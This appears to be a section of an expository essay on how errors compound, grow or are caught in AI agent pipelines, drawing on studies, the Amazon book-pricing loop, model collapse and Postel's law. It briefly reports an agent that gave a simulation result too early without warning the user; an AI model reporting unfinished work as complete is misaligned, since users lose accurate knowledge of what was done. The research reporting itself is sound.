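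The T² limit assumes that each step is either right or wrong and can add only a fixed amount to the total error, but a steering angle can be wrong by any amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that in tasks with continuous actions like steering, the imitator's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the controlled system is stable, meaning that disturbances would die away under a fixed sequence of actions. The proof covers programs that learn only from the recordings and respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation. It doesn't rule out better results for programs that, for example, plan several actions at a time or learn from an expert whose recordings cover a wider range of situations.

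### Recovery from mistakes

In a March 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the compounding formula to language models. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on those before it. LeCun argued that if every token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. At e = 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time.

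The arithmetic is correct, but the argument needs the assumption that an answer never returns to the right path. A model can write a wrong intermediate result, find that it contradicts something else, and replace it. Suppose that an agent on the right path leaves it with probability e at each step, and that an agent off the path returns with probability r. If x is the share of agents on the path, then xe leave at each step and (1 − x)r return. The two flows balance when

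x = r / (r + e).

With an error rate of e = 1% and a recovery rate of r = 20% per step, the share of agents on the right path settles at about 95%, however long the job is. Without any recovery, only 0.004% would still be there after 1,000 steps. If recovery is as rare as error, at 1%, the share settles at 50%. So most agents can be on the right path even late in a long job if recovery is much more likely than error. But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can return, and it has little reason to check when an error produces no warning. Recovery also comes too late if another program has already acted on the mistake, for example by sending a payment.

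Tests of complete tasks leave room for such recovery, since they usually judge the result and not every step. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

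This progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models are doomed, but it doesn't show whether they now make fewer errors or correct more of them. Suppose a task contains one important decision for every minute of human work. A 12-hour task then has 720 decisions, and an agent that never corrects a mistake would need 99.9% accuracy per decision to complete half of such tasks. An agent that corrects most of its mistakes could do as well with much lower accuracy. Both kinds of improvement probably contributed to the longer horizons.

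METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which show how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. Under the compounding formula, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the accuracy per step. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, which implies about 93 minutes at 80%. METR's actual estimate for 80% was 27 minutes. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and completes some long ones. The formula ignores this variation, so it overestimates the length of task that a model can complete reliably, as well as underestimating success on very long tasks.

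Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most programs that act on results that no person has read. At 99% success, the formula gives a horizon 1.5% as long as the one at 50%, or about 10 minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is 12 hours. If the pattern for Claude Opus 4.5 holds for newer models, the true horizon is even shorter.

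## When errors grow or shrink between components

The compounding formula treats each step as right or wrong, so it gives how often a job goes wrong but not how badly. Another part of the argument against unread outputs is that a single error can grow as later components build on it. Some components enlarge the errors they receive, and others shrink them. The same component can do either, depending on the size of the error and what the component is connected to.

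### Gain

The gain of a component is the size of the error leaving it divided by the size of the error entering it. Suppose a program subtracts costs of €950,000 from revenue of €1,000,000 and reports a profit of €50,000. If the revenue figure is 1% too high, the reported profit is €60,000, which is 20% too high, so the gain is 20. A program that averages twelve similar monthly figures has a gain of about 1/12 for an error in one of them, because a figure that is 12% too high raises the average by about 1%. For small percentage errors in a single input, the gain equals the condition number.

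In a pipeline, the gains multiply. Over five stages, a gain of 1.2 makes an error about 2.5 times as large (1.2⁵ = 2.49), while a gain of 0.8 cuts it to about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Each stage can also add its own error, which later stages enlarge or shrink. The table shows how a 1% error entering the first stage changes, and the total error if every stage adds 1%. The totals are for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction.

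| Gain per stage | 1% error after 5 stages | After 20 stages | Total after 5 stages if each adds 1% | After 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33% | 0.01% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 2.5% | 38% | 7.4% | 187% |

With a gain of 0.8, the total error never exceeds 5%, however long the pipeline is. With a gain of 1, it rises steadily, and with 1.2 it soon makes the result useless. So errors can accumulate even when no component amplifies them, but the total stays limited if the components shrink old errors fast enough. A single component with a high gain can undo this shrinking. Cancelling the subtraction's gain of 20 would take 14 stages with a gain of 0.8.

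### Thresholds, saturation and loops

Multiplying gains works only if each component responds in proportion to the error, and many do not. A program with a threshold, such as the €10,000 limit on payments, has no single gain, because an error has no effect unless it moves the amount across the limit.

A larger error can do less damage than a smaller one. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put mistakes into the messages of one agent in a team writing code. When they raised the share of wrong lines in a faulty message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the mistakes became so conspicuous that other agents asked for corrections. In another case, they inserted a mistake next to one the agent had already made. A second agent objected only to the inserted mistake, but the resulting rewrite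 fixed both.

Growth also has to stop somewhere. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error among agents that exchange messages, much as epidemiologists model an infection. At first, the share of agents holding the error changes in each round by a factor of about

(1 − δ) + βρ(A),

where β is the strength with which the error passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how densely the links connect the agents. If every agent hears from exactly four others, ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the factor is 1.2 and the error spreads. With β = 0.04, it is 0.96 and the error dies out. The formula describes only the early rounds, since an agent that already holds the error can't catch it again and the curve flattens as the agents fill up. A gain measured at the start will therefore overestimate the later spread, and one measured near the end will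 make a contagious error look harmless.

Loops matter most here because they apply a modest gain many times. In a loop, a component's output returns to it as input, either directly or through other components. An error fades if the gain around the loop is below 1, but if the gain is above 1, it grows until it reaches a limit or somebody intervenes.

### Two pricing programs and a biology book

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon produced a loop of this kind. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Eisen, describes how a colleague went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. The two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and both prices went up the next day.

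Eisen followed the prices and worked out each seller's rule. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, presumably to be the cheapest by a small margin. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it.

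Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays put. Together they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

a rise of about 26.8%. If bordeebook's price had started at $100, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 would be

ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln 1.2684 ≈ 52.

At one round a day, that is about seven and a half weeks. Eisen's observations fit the calculation. He saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds at the same rate would bring it almost exactly to the peak.

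Each program copied the other's price correctly and did the arithmetic correctly, so a check on whether it had followed its rule would have passed every time. The mistake was to use the other program's price as evidence of what the book was worth, when that price mostly reflected the program's own price from the day before.

A price ceiling set by either seller would have stopped the climb. Starting from $100, the price passes $1,000 in the tenth round. If bordeebook had capped its price at $1,000, profnath would have settled at $998.30, and neither price would have changed again. A rule against raising the price by more than 20% at a time would only have slowed the climb, because 0.9983 × 1.2 is still above 1. The price would have passed $23 million after 68 or 69 rounds instead of 52.

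A better ceiling would have used information from outside the loop, such as the prices of used copies, which did not depend on either program. A limit of ten times the cheapest used price, or about $355, would have taken effect in the sixth round.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again 1.270589 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed, and Fortune (2020) points out that the programs could otherwise have carried on. Resetting the price does not change the gain, so if both sellers had kept their rules, the price would have been back above $23 million in about 51 rounds.

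Nobody lost much here, because a million dollars was too absurd a price for anyone to pay. But with a daily gain of 1.01, the loop would have raised the price from $100 to $200 in 70 days, and a buyer might have just thought the book was expensive.

### Predicting the spread from single agents

Two multipliers describe the booksellers completely, but a language model has no such multiplier and may repeat a wrong input, correct it, or do something in between. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the average response of each agent in a team and use those measurements to predict how the whole team would react to an error, a method they call REPA.

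Researchers run the same question through the same team of agents twice. The second run differs only by an inserted error, such as a wrong date. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent and scores from 0 to 1 how much that agent's input and output have changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. The clean run does not have to be correct, because the scores measure only the difference the inserted error makes.

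The researchers use many such pairs to fit two sets of coefficients for each agent. The first describes how changes in earlier agents' messages affect this agent's input. The second describes how changes in its input affect its output, and is in effect the agent's gain. Because there are four kinds of error and one kind may lead to another, the gain is a table of 16 numbers. For example, a factual error in the input may lead to irrelevant material in the output.

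REPA predicts the final result by starting from the inserted error and working through the team in order, using its own predictions for the earlier agents. In an invented example with one kind of error, an error of 0.5 reaches a research agent with a gain of 0.8, which passes on 0.4 to two analysts. One analyst has a gain of 0.5 and passes on 0.2, and the other has a gain of 0.9 and passes on 0.36. A writer's input picks up 0.6 of the first analyst's error and 0.7 of the second's, or 0.12 + 0.252 = 0.372. If the writer has a gain of 1, the final answer is off by 0.372, and the team's overall gain is 0.372/0.5, or about 0.74. When agents give each other feedback, REPA treats each round as a new set of agents, which turns the loop into a longer pipeline.

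Yu and colleagues allow no negative coefficients, so errors that arrive by two routes can add up in the prediction but never cancel. The prediction also has its own error, because whatever the fitted coefficients do not account for at one agent carries through the rest of the calculation, where later stages can enlarge it.

One study tested six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. When wrong information went to all the agents that received the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six arrangements. When it went to one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

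A single wrong input caused only a small loss, which is evidence against the claim that errors generally grow. The other agents in these teams usually had the correct information and could outweigh the one that did not. When every agent starts from the same wrong fact, none has the correct information to counter it. The effect of a shared error also depended on how the team was arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team whose agents all exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% in a team built around rounds of feedback.

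REPA was good at ranking these conditions by how strongly an error would spread. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models. A regression that went straight from the inserted error to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, scored 0.36 to 0.58, so knowing how each agent responds and which agents pass messages to which improves the predictions.

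The predicted amounts were much less accurate. REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. In a wider test covering ten subjects, it ranked conditions well for questions about photosynthesis (0.82), but its average error was 0.39. For questions about DNA, it scored 0.93 on ranking, with an average error of 0.02. A designer could use such predictions to decide which of two arrangements to worry about, but not to guarantee that an error will stay below a given limit.

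The measurements also helped locate faults. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a team, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that measured only how much each agent's output had changed. In a separate test with one or two agents disabled, restoring only the agent REPA picked raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of an intact team.

The correlations warrant caution. All three models come from one family, and the teams had fixed arrangements and used no outside tools. The observer, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, is also a language model, and its scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well for invented content (0.60). That comparison used a newer scoring method than the predictions did. Under the older method, the observer saw a note about the inserted error and an instruction to ignore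 it. If the note influenced the scores, the errors may look more traceable than they were. The falls in accuracy don't have this problem because they come from comparing final answers with known correct ones, although a language model made that comparison too.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the gain

Huang and colleagues compared three team structures by making one agent in each team faulty. In linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, performance fell by 23.7%. In flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, it fell by 10.5%, and in hierarchical teams by 5.5%. They attribute the small drop in hierarchical teams to a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer and can choose among them. In a linear team, each agent receives only one version and has to work with it.

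The order is more trustworthy than the numbers. The paper's conclusion gives two figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%, depending on how the researchers created the errors. They tested only two systems of each type, and one linear system and one flat system only wrote code, which was by far the most fragile of the four tasks. The tests also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. In both systems where the researchers compared the two, a fault in the agent that assigns tasks did more harm than a fault in the agent that carries them out.

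In a larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

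The plain failure rates are far closer together. A single agent failed on 53% of tasks and independent agents on 63%, which is 1.18 times as many. Teams with a coordinator, teams of equals and a hybrid of the two all came within 3% of the single agent's failure rate. Kim and colleagues put whole-task amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they controlled for other features of the arrangements, such as coordination overhead, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

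Their independent agents also had no chance to correct each other, by design, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the arrangements where agents or a coordinator checked the work, factual errors fell by 23% on average, yet these teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so the computation used for communication seems to have offset the benefit of checking. A coordinated team did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate enquiries. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the last.

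*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) records the answer at each stage of a three-stage pipeline, which is enough to calculate something close to a gain. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on it, and a critic gives the final answer. Planners' error rates ranged from 0.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming) to 40.5% (GPT-4o on a set of school and university entrance exams). The table shows what happened to GPT-4o's errors.

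| Questions | GPT-4o planner wrong | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in all three roles | Final answer wrong, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |

The gain in the number of errors is the final error rate divided by the planner's. A gain above 1 would mean the later stages added errors overall, which happened in none of these pipelines. With GPT-4o in every role, the gain is 0.56 for the exams and 1 for the other two sets, where the two later stages brought no net improvement. With different models in the later roles, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.68.

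However, Gemini may have achieved these low gains largely by replacing GPT-4o's answers with its own. It can answer the questions by itself, and on the exams it scored slightly higher alone (92.4%) than as the critic in this pipeline (90.9%). A component can reduce errors this way only if it has the original question and can answer it. The forecasting program that uses a company's ledger can't do this, because it has neither the invoices nor any way to read them.

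Barrak also reports that a structured handoff between stages improved accuracy on the programming questions by up to 36 points. That largest gain came in a pipeline made up entirely of Claude, and probably had little to do with later stages repairing errors. Claude was wrong on 46% of these questions when it worked alone with the ordinary prompt, but on only 3.9% as the planner in the structured pipeline. Most of the improvement therefore happened before any later stage received the answer, perhaps because of how the prompt was written.

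*From Spark to Fire* found that errors spread fastest in networks that were highly connected or relied on a hub, whereas the studies above seem to favour a central agent. The findings are compatible if the hub's effect depends on what it does. A coordinator that compares several versions before passing one on has a low gain for an error in any one of them, but one that accepts a wrong claim and sends it to everybody turns a local error into a shared one. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, shared errors reduced accuracy several times as much as local ones. Adding a central agent concentrates both the risk and the checking, so the designer has to make sure the agent has several versions to compare.

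### Training on model outputs

Language model training forms a much slower loop, with each round taking months or years. People publish model-written text on the web, and developers train new models on text collected there.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model only on that text, and repeated the process. They called the resulting degradation model collapse. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

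A simple statistical case shows why variety disappears. Suppose each generation estimates the average and spread of a population from 100 random samples, then produces the samples for the next generation. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate tends to understate the spread slightly, so the expected variance in each generation is 99% of the one before. Nothing in the loop corrects for this loss, so after 100 generations the expected variance is only 37% of the original.

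Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not throw away their old data. They compared two ways of training a simple model, linear regression. If each generation's output replaces the data before it, the error after n generations is n times that of the first. This matches the gain table's row for a gain of 1, where old errors persist and each round adds a new one. If each generation's output joins a pool that still contains the real data, the i-th generation contributes an error proportional to 1/i², because each new output is a smaller share of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

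The real data limit the error because they come from outside the loop, just as the price of used copies could have limited the booksellers' prices. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder. The difference between the two papers is therefore less about the mathematics than about which experiment resembles practice. The guarantee also assumes that each model trains on the entire pool. If a developer can train on only a fixed-size sample, the share of human text in that sample will fall as the pool grows.

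As of late 2026, the leading models show no sign of a general collapse. METR's time horizons kept lengthening into 2026, after several years of machine-written text spreading across the web. This doesn't show that a closed loop would be safe, because developers keep older human text, filter what they collect and can select generated text that passes a test, such as code that runs correctly. A model can also improve on software tasks while losing rare content, such as facts about small towns or phrases from a minority language, and an average score on common tasks would not reveal the loss.

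## Detecting errors before later components build on them

An error spreads only if the components that receive it let it pass. The last premise of the argument against unread outputs is that components let errors pass because they don't detect them. Designers can respond by placing a gate between two components, meaning a check that can stop, correct or return an output. How many errors a gate catches depends mostly on what it can compare the output with.

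### Format checks and forced structure

A format check can confirm from the output alone that a record is valid JSON (a text format programs use to exchange named fields), that it has a field called "amount", and that the field holds a number. But as Allman (2011) notes in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, an essay on internet standards, "grammar describes syntax but not semantics". A content check also needs something to compare the value with, such as the scanned invoice or the rule that the items on an invoice must add up to its total.

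Developers can make most format errors impossible through constrained decoding. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model works out which tokens the required structure allows at that point, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token t in A is

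P(t) / (sum of P over all tokens in A).

The software repeats this for every token, so the finished output has the required structure unless the model reaches its length limit first.

The constraint uses no information about the invoice, so it can't favour a true amount over a false one. It can also make silent errors more likely. Suppose a stain covers part of an amount that is really 1,250.00. Without the constraint, the model would write "illegible" with a probability of 70%, "1250.00" with 20% and "1520.00" with 10%. If the field must hold a number, the software rules out "illegible", and the other two probabilities rise to 67% and 33%. This prevents the loud error that "illegible" would have caused, but raises the chance of a silent one from 10% to 33%. A designer can avoid this by making "illegible" a permitted value and sending those invoices to a clerk.

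### Complete records in Microsoft's shift logs

Output with a valid structure can still lack required information. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. A language model received the whole log and wrote the whole summary as JSON. Every summary parsed, but none had content in all the required sections. Some sections lacked their fields and others were empty lists, which the next crew could easily have taken to mean a quiet shift.

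The team checked each field in the summary and found that more than half of the values already existed in the log, including times, entry numbers and the severity the operator had assigned. Ordinary code now copies these values. The model decides only what requires interpretation, such as which section an entry belongs in, and attaches the entry's number to each decision so that the code can match it to the right record. If the model returns its own version of a copied value, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

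This raised the share of complete summaries from zero to 47%, or 7 of the 15 test logs. In all the remaining failures, the operator logged no system conditions and the program left sections empty. The team changed the program to state what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The share rose to 73% and then to 100%, and a reader could tell an uneventful shift from a program fault.

The 15 logs were synthetic, and the team seems to have used the same ones to find the faults and to confirm the repairs. Even on fresh logs, 15 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a failure rate of about 20%. The score measures completeness, so a summary that puts an entry in the wrong section can still pass. The evidence is stronger for the copied fields. The team removed the model's copying errors there by no longer asking it to copy them, and tests confirmed that the values matched the log.

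### Check digits

The issuer of a number can build a check into it, as banks do with international bank account numbers. In a simplified version, a bank adds two digits to the account number 40718823, chosen so that the whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Those digits are 94, making the full number 4071882394. If a model misreads one digit and returns 4071882494, the remainder is 4, so the accounting program rejects the number.

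The method catches every error in a single digit. Such an error changes the number by k × 10ʲ, where k is between 1 and 9 and j depends on the digit's position. Since 97 is prime and divides neither k nor 10ʲ, the remainder always changes. The method also catches swaps of two different neighbouring digits, a and b, because they change the number by 9 × (a − b) × 10ʲ, which is not a multiple of 97 either. A random number has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

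Check digits leave gaps between valid numbers, so a program can detect a number that is slightly wrong. They can't catch the error if the model copies another supplier's number in full, because that number is also valid. After rejecting a number, the program should have the model reread the scan, because if it only asks for a number that passes, the model may make one up.

Amounts have no check digits, but an invoice often contains the same information twice. For example, if the model reports a total of 1,520.00, adding up the items and getting 1,250.00 reveals the mistake.

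### Altered figures in a financial pipeline

Later components might still detect an error that passes the first handoff. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this with a chain of four language-model agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text.

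Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions through the pipeline and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their illustration of the danger, Boeing's costs become $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer links it to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

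To find the alterations, they then had a GPT-4o judge flag suspicious claims without seeing any source, and used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output examined | Found by the model judge | Found by comparison with correct figures | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
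| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, when figures became calculations, and fell again when calculations became prose. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 alterations (23.7%) escaped both methods. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline destroys the information needed to verify a claim. They also state that every alteration was detectable at the first stage, but only 97.7% were, and their data show only that each one was detectable at some stage.

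Most of the alterations must still have been detectable at the end, since comparison with the correct figures found two-thirds of them. Some of the others may no longer have been in the report, because agents drop figures as they calculate and summarise. The judge's results are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar don't give its rate of false alarms, and a judge that flagged every number would find every alteration.

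In a further experiment, they ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three arrangements.

| Result | No check | Check after the last agent | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

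Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The first two columns therefore amount to the same pipeline run twice, and the differences between them probably reflect chance. Each gate, however, identified the wrong figures for the next agent and supplied the right ones, so the arrangements differed in their power to correct errors as well as in their timing. A fair test of timing would let the final check return the report to the writer with the right figures.

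Singh and Pawar's gates also had the correct figures, which a company using such a pipeline would not have. The company's gates would have to look up each number in the filings and would sometimes find the wrong one. They would probably reject correct values more often than Singh and Pawar's gates, which did so in only 1 of 266 interventions.

Nearly all the benefit came from the first gate, which flagged 75.4% of the alterations. All three gates together flagged 76.9%. The second gate flagged 51.7% and the third 10.7%, but these are shares of all 346 alterations, many of which had disappeared before the third gate. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the writer's output, so the third gate flagged roughly 43% of those it could have caught. Of the alterations that reached them, the first gate flagged 78% and the second 74%. Singh and Pawar take the published rates as evidence that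 errors become nearly impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. The adjusted rates also show that errors were harder to catch in prose, but the difference is much smaller.

Extra gates also caught fewer alterations than a simple calculation predicts. Multiplying the three miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) suggests that about 11% of the alterations should have passed all three gates, but 23% did, probably because every gate used the same method and failed on the same rounded or reformatted numbers.

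Catching an error did not always repair it. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps help explain the lower quality score. The evaluator judged only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

The exact rates will change with better models. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to several judges, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the judges missed plausible dollar amounts more often than implausible percentages. The alterations were large, and Singh and Pawar expect gates to catch fewer of the errors smaller than 5%.

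Checking early still has practical advantages. Verifying that costs were $71.2 billion means looking up one figure in the filing, whereas an 8.3% rise takes two figures and a calculation to verify. An early correction also spares later agents from redoing their work. A designer can make late checks easier by attaching a source reference to every figure, as with the entry numbers in Microsoft's summaries. Singh and Pawar did not test that alternative.

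### Silent errors in complete systems

Singh and Pawar created their errors deliberately, whereas *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that agents made by themselves while simulating the movement of atoms. The paper distinguishes benign, silent and loud errors, and gives the example of an agent that should advance a simulation in steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). With steps of 1 femtosecond, the simulation takes longer than necessary but its result is valid, so the error is benign. With steps of 3 femtoseconds, the simulation finishes and looks normal but its physics is wrong, so the error is silent. With steps of 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes, so the error is loud.

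The simulation program checks each script's syntax before running it, and every script in the tests passed. But on one task, measuring how far lithium ions move in a liquid, only 1% of the basic agent's scripts were right. The rest used a valid option that subtracted the wrong quantity. When a second model marked the relevant passages in the program's manual, 66% were right. On a task about heat conduction, marking passages raised the share of correct scripts from 42% to 72%, and a committee of model reviewers raised it to 95%. Because the reviewers could compare the scripts with the manual, they noticed that scripts lacked an option it called for.

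Park and colleagues also ran the complete system 30 times on the lithium task. Experts judged that 22 runs had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors, with no loud errors. A single agent with the same instructions and tools produced 17 correct runs, 1 with a loud error and 12 with silent errors. Across both tests, 16 of the 17 seriously wrong runs had silent errors. The researchers caution that the single agent could have done better with more tuning, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is more reliable.

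In four of the complete system's runs, the agent reported a result before the simulation had run long enough. In three of them, it warned the user and recommended a longer run, so the experts counted the error as benign. They counted the fourth error as silent because the agent gave no warning.

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system in daily use that had 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, in which automatic indicators stayed green during a failure. Eight of these involved skipped operational steps or faulty diagnostic tools, and five involved error reports that disappeared or lost their content on the way. Four came from wrong assumptions in the design, and one from a quirk of the computer's environment.

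In the other four, the system turned a fault into convincing false content. One began when a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to fail. The program wrote its error messages to the channel that the next step read as data. A language model meant to find themes in the user's notes received these messages instead and wrote about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The user received this as an ordinary news digest. Sending error messages to a separate channel stopped the next step from reading them as data.

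The system had 4,286 tests and 827 automatic checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures. They had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The study includes only failures that the tests missed, so these figures don't measure how good the tests were in general. It also covers a single system, whose operators classified the incidents themselves.

An audit of 15 incidents found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, and could have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 cases. Most of the incidents involved something nobody had thought to check. Designers can therefore expect checks to stop familiar errors much better than new ones.

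A gate can also stop working without anyone noticing. In the same system, 67 checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. The operators found out when they deliberately introduced a fault and the check for it did not react. Testing automatic checks with deliberate faults is as necessary as planting wrong invoices to measure how many a clerk catches.

Together, the two studies support the premise that later components do not detect errors when they have no relevant check. Park and colleagues' reviewers show that a component can detect many errors when it has a source to compare the work with.

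### Accepting imperfect input or failing fast

A program that does notice a problem can reject the input or try to make sense of it. Jon Postel, who edited the early technical standards of the internet, recommended that programs follow the rules strictly when sending data but accept imperfect data from others. Independent teams often read the same standard differently, and this tolerance let their programs communicate anyway. It also makes standards easier to change. Allman explains that if older programs ignore a field that is supposed to be zero, a later version of the standard can use the field without breaking them.

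Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, argues that programs should stop at the first sign of trouble. Suppose a developer misspells the setting for the maximum number of connections. A tolerant program uses a default of 10 and seems fine until customers complain of slowdowns, which may take days to explain. A program that fails fast stops immediately with an error message identifying the missing setting, and the developer fixes it in 30 seconds. To spare customers from crashes, Shore's design for a batch-processing program reports a failed item to the administrator and continues with the next. The UK flight-plan software couldn't set one plan aside in this way.

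*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) partly settled the debate about internet standards. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, published it as RFC 9413. Thomson and Schinazi accept that programs must survive other programs' defects and deliberate attacks, but they object to silently accepting input that the rules don't provide for. When existing programs tolerate a mistake, the programmer who made it has no reason to correct it, and every new program has to tolerate it too. The mistake eventually becomes part of the standard in practice. They recommend clear error messages that prompt somebody to repair the program at fault.

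The advice applies only where people can update the software. It also became milder over time. The document began as a draft named "postel-was-wrong", and *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2021) still advised avoiding the principle altogether for actively maintained protocols. The board's approval of the final version was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the guidance suited every situation.

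Thomson and Schinazi also describe a compromise. Networks on the internet use a protocol called BGP to share which routes are available, and a network can pass on an invalid value from another network without detecting it. The original rule was to reset the whole connection with the neighbour that sent the value. Many operators instead discarded only the affected route and kept the neighbour's other routes, and a later standard adopted this practice.

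Whether a system should accept malformed input depends on what it does with that input. Archives have good reason to accept it, and *Postel's Law again* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) argues that most objections to Postel's law don't apply to digital preservation. An archive that rejects a malformed web page may lose it for good, while storing the page triggers no payment or other action. A web browser can also display a flawed page as best it can, since a person will look at the result.

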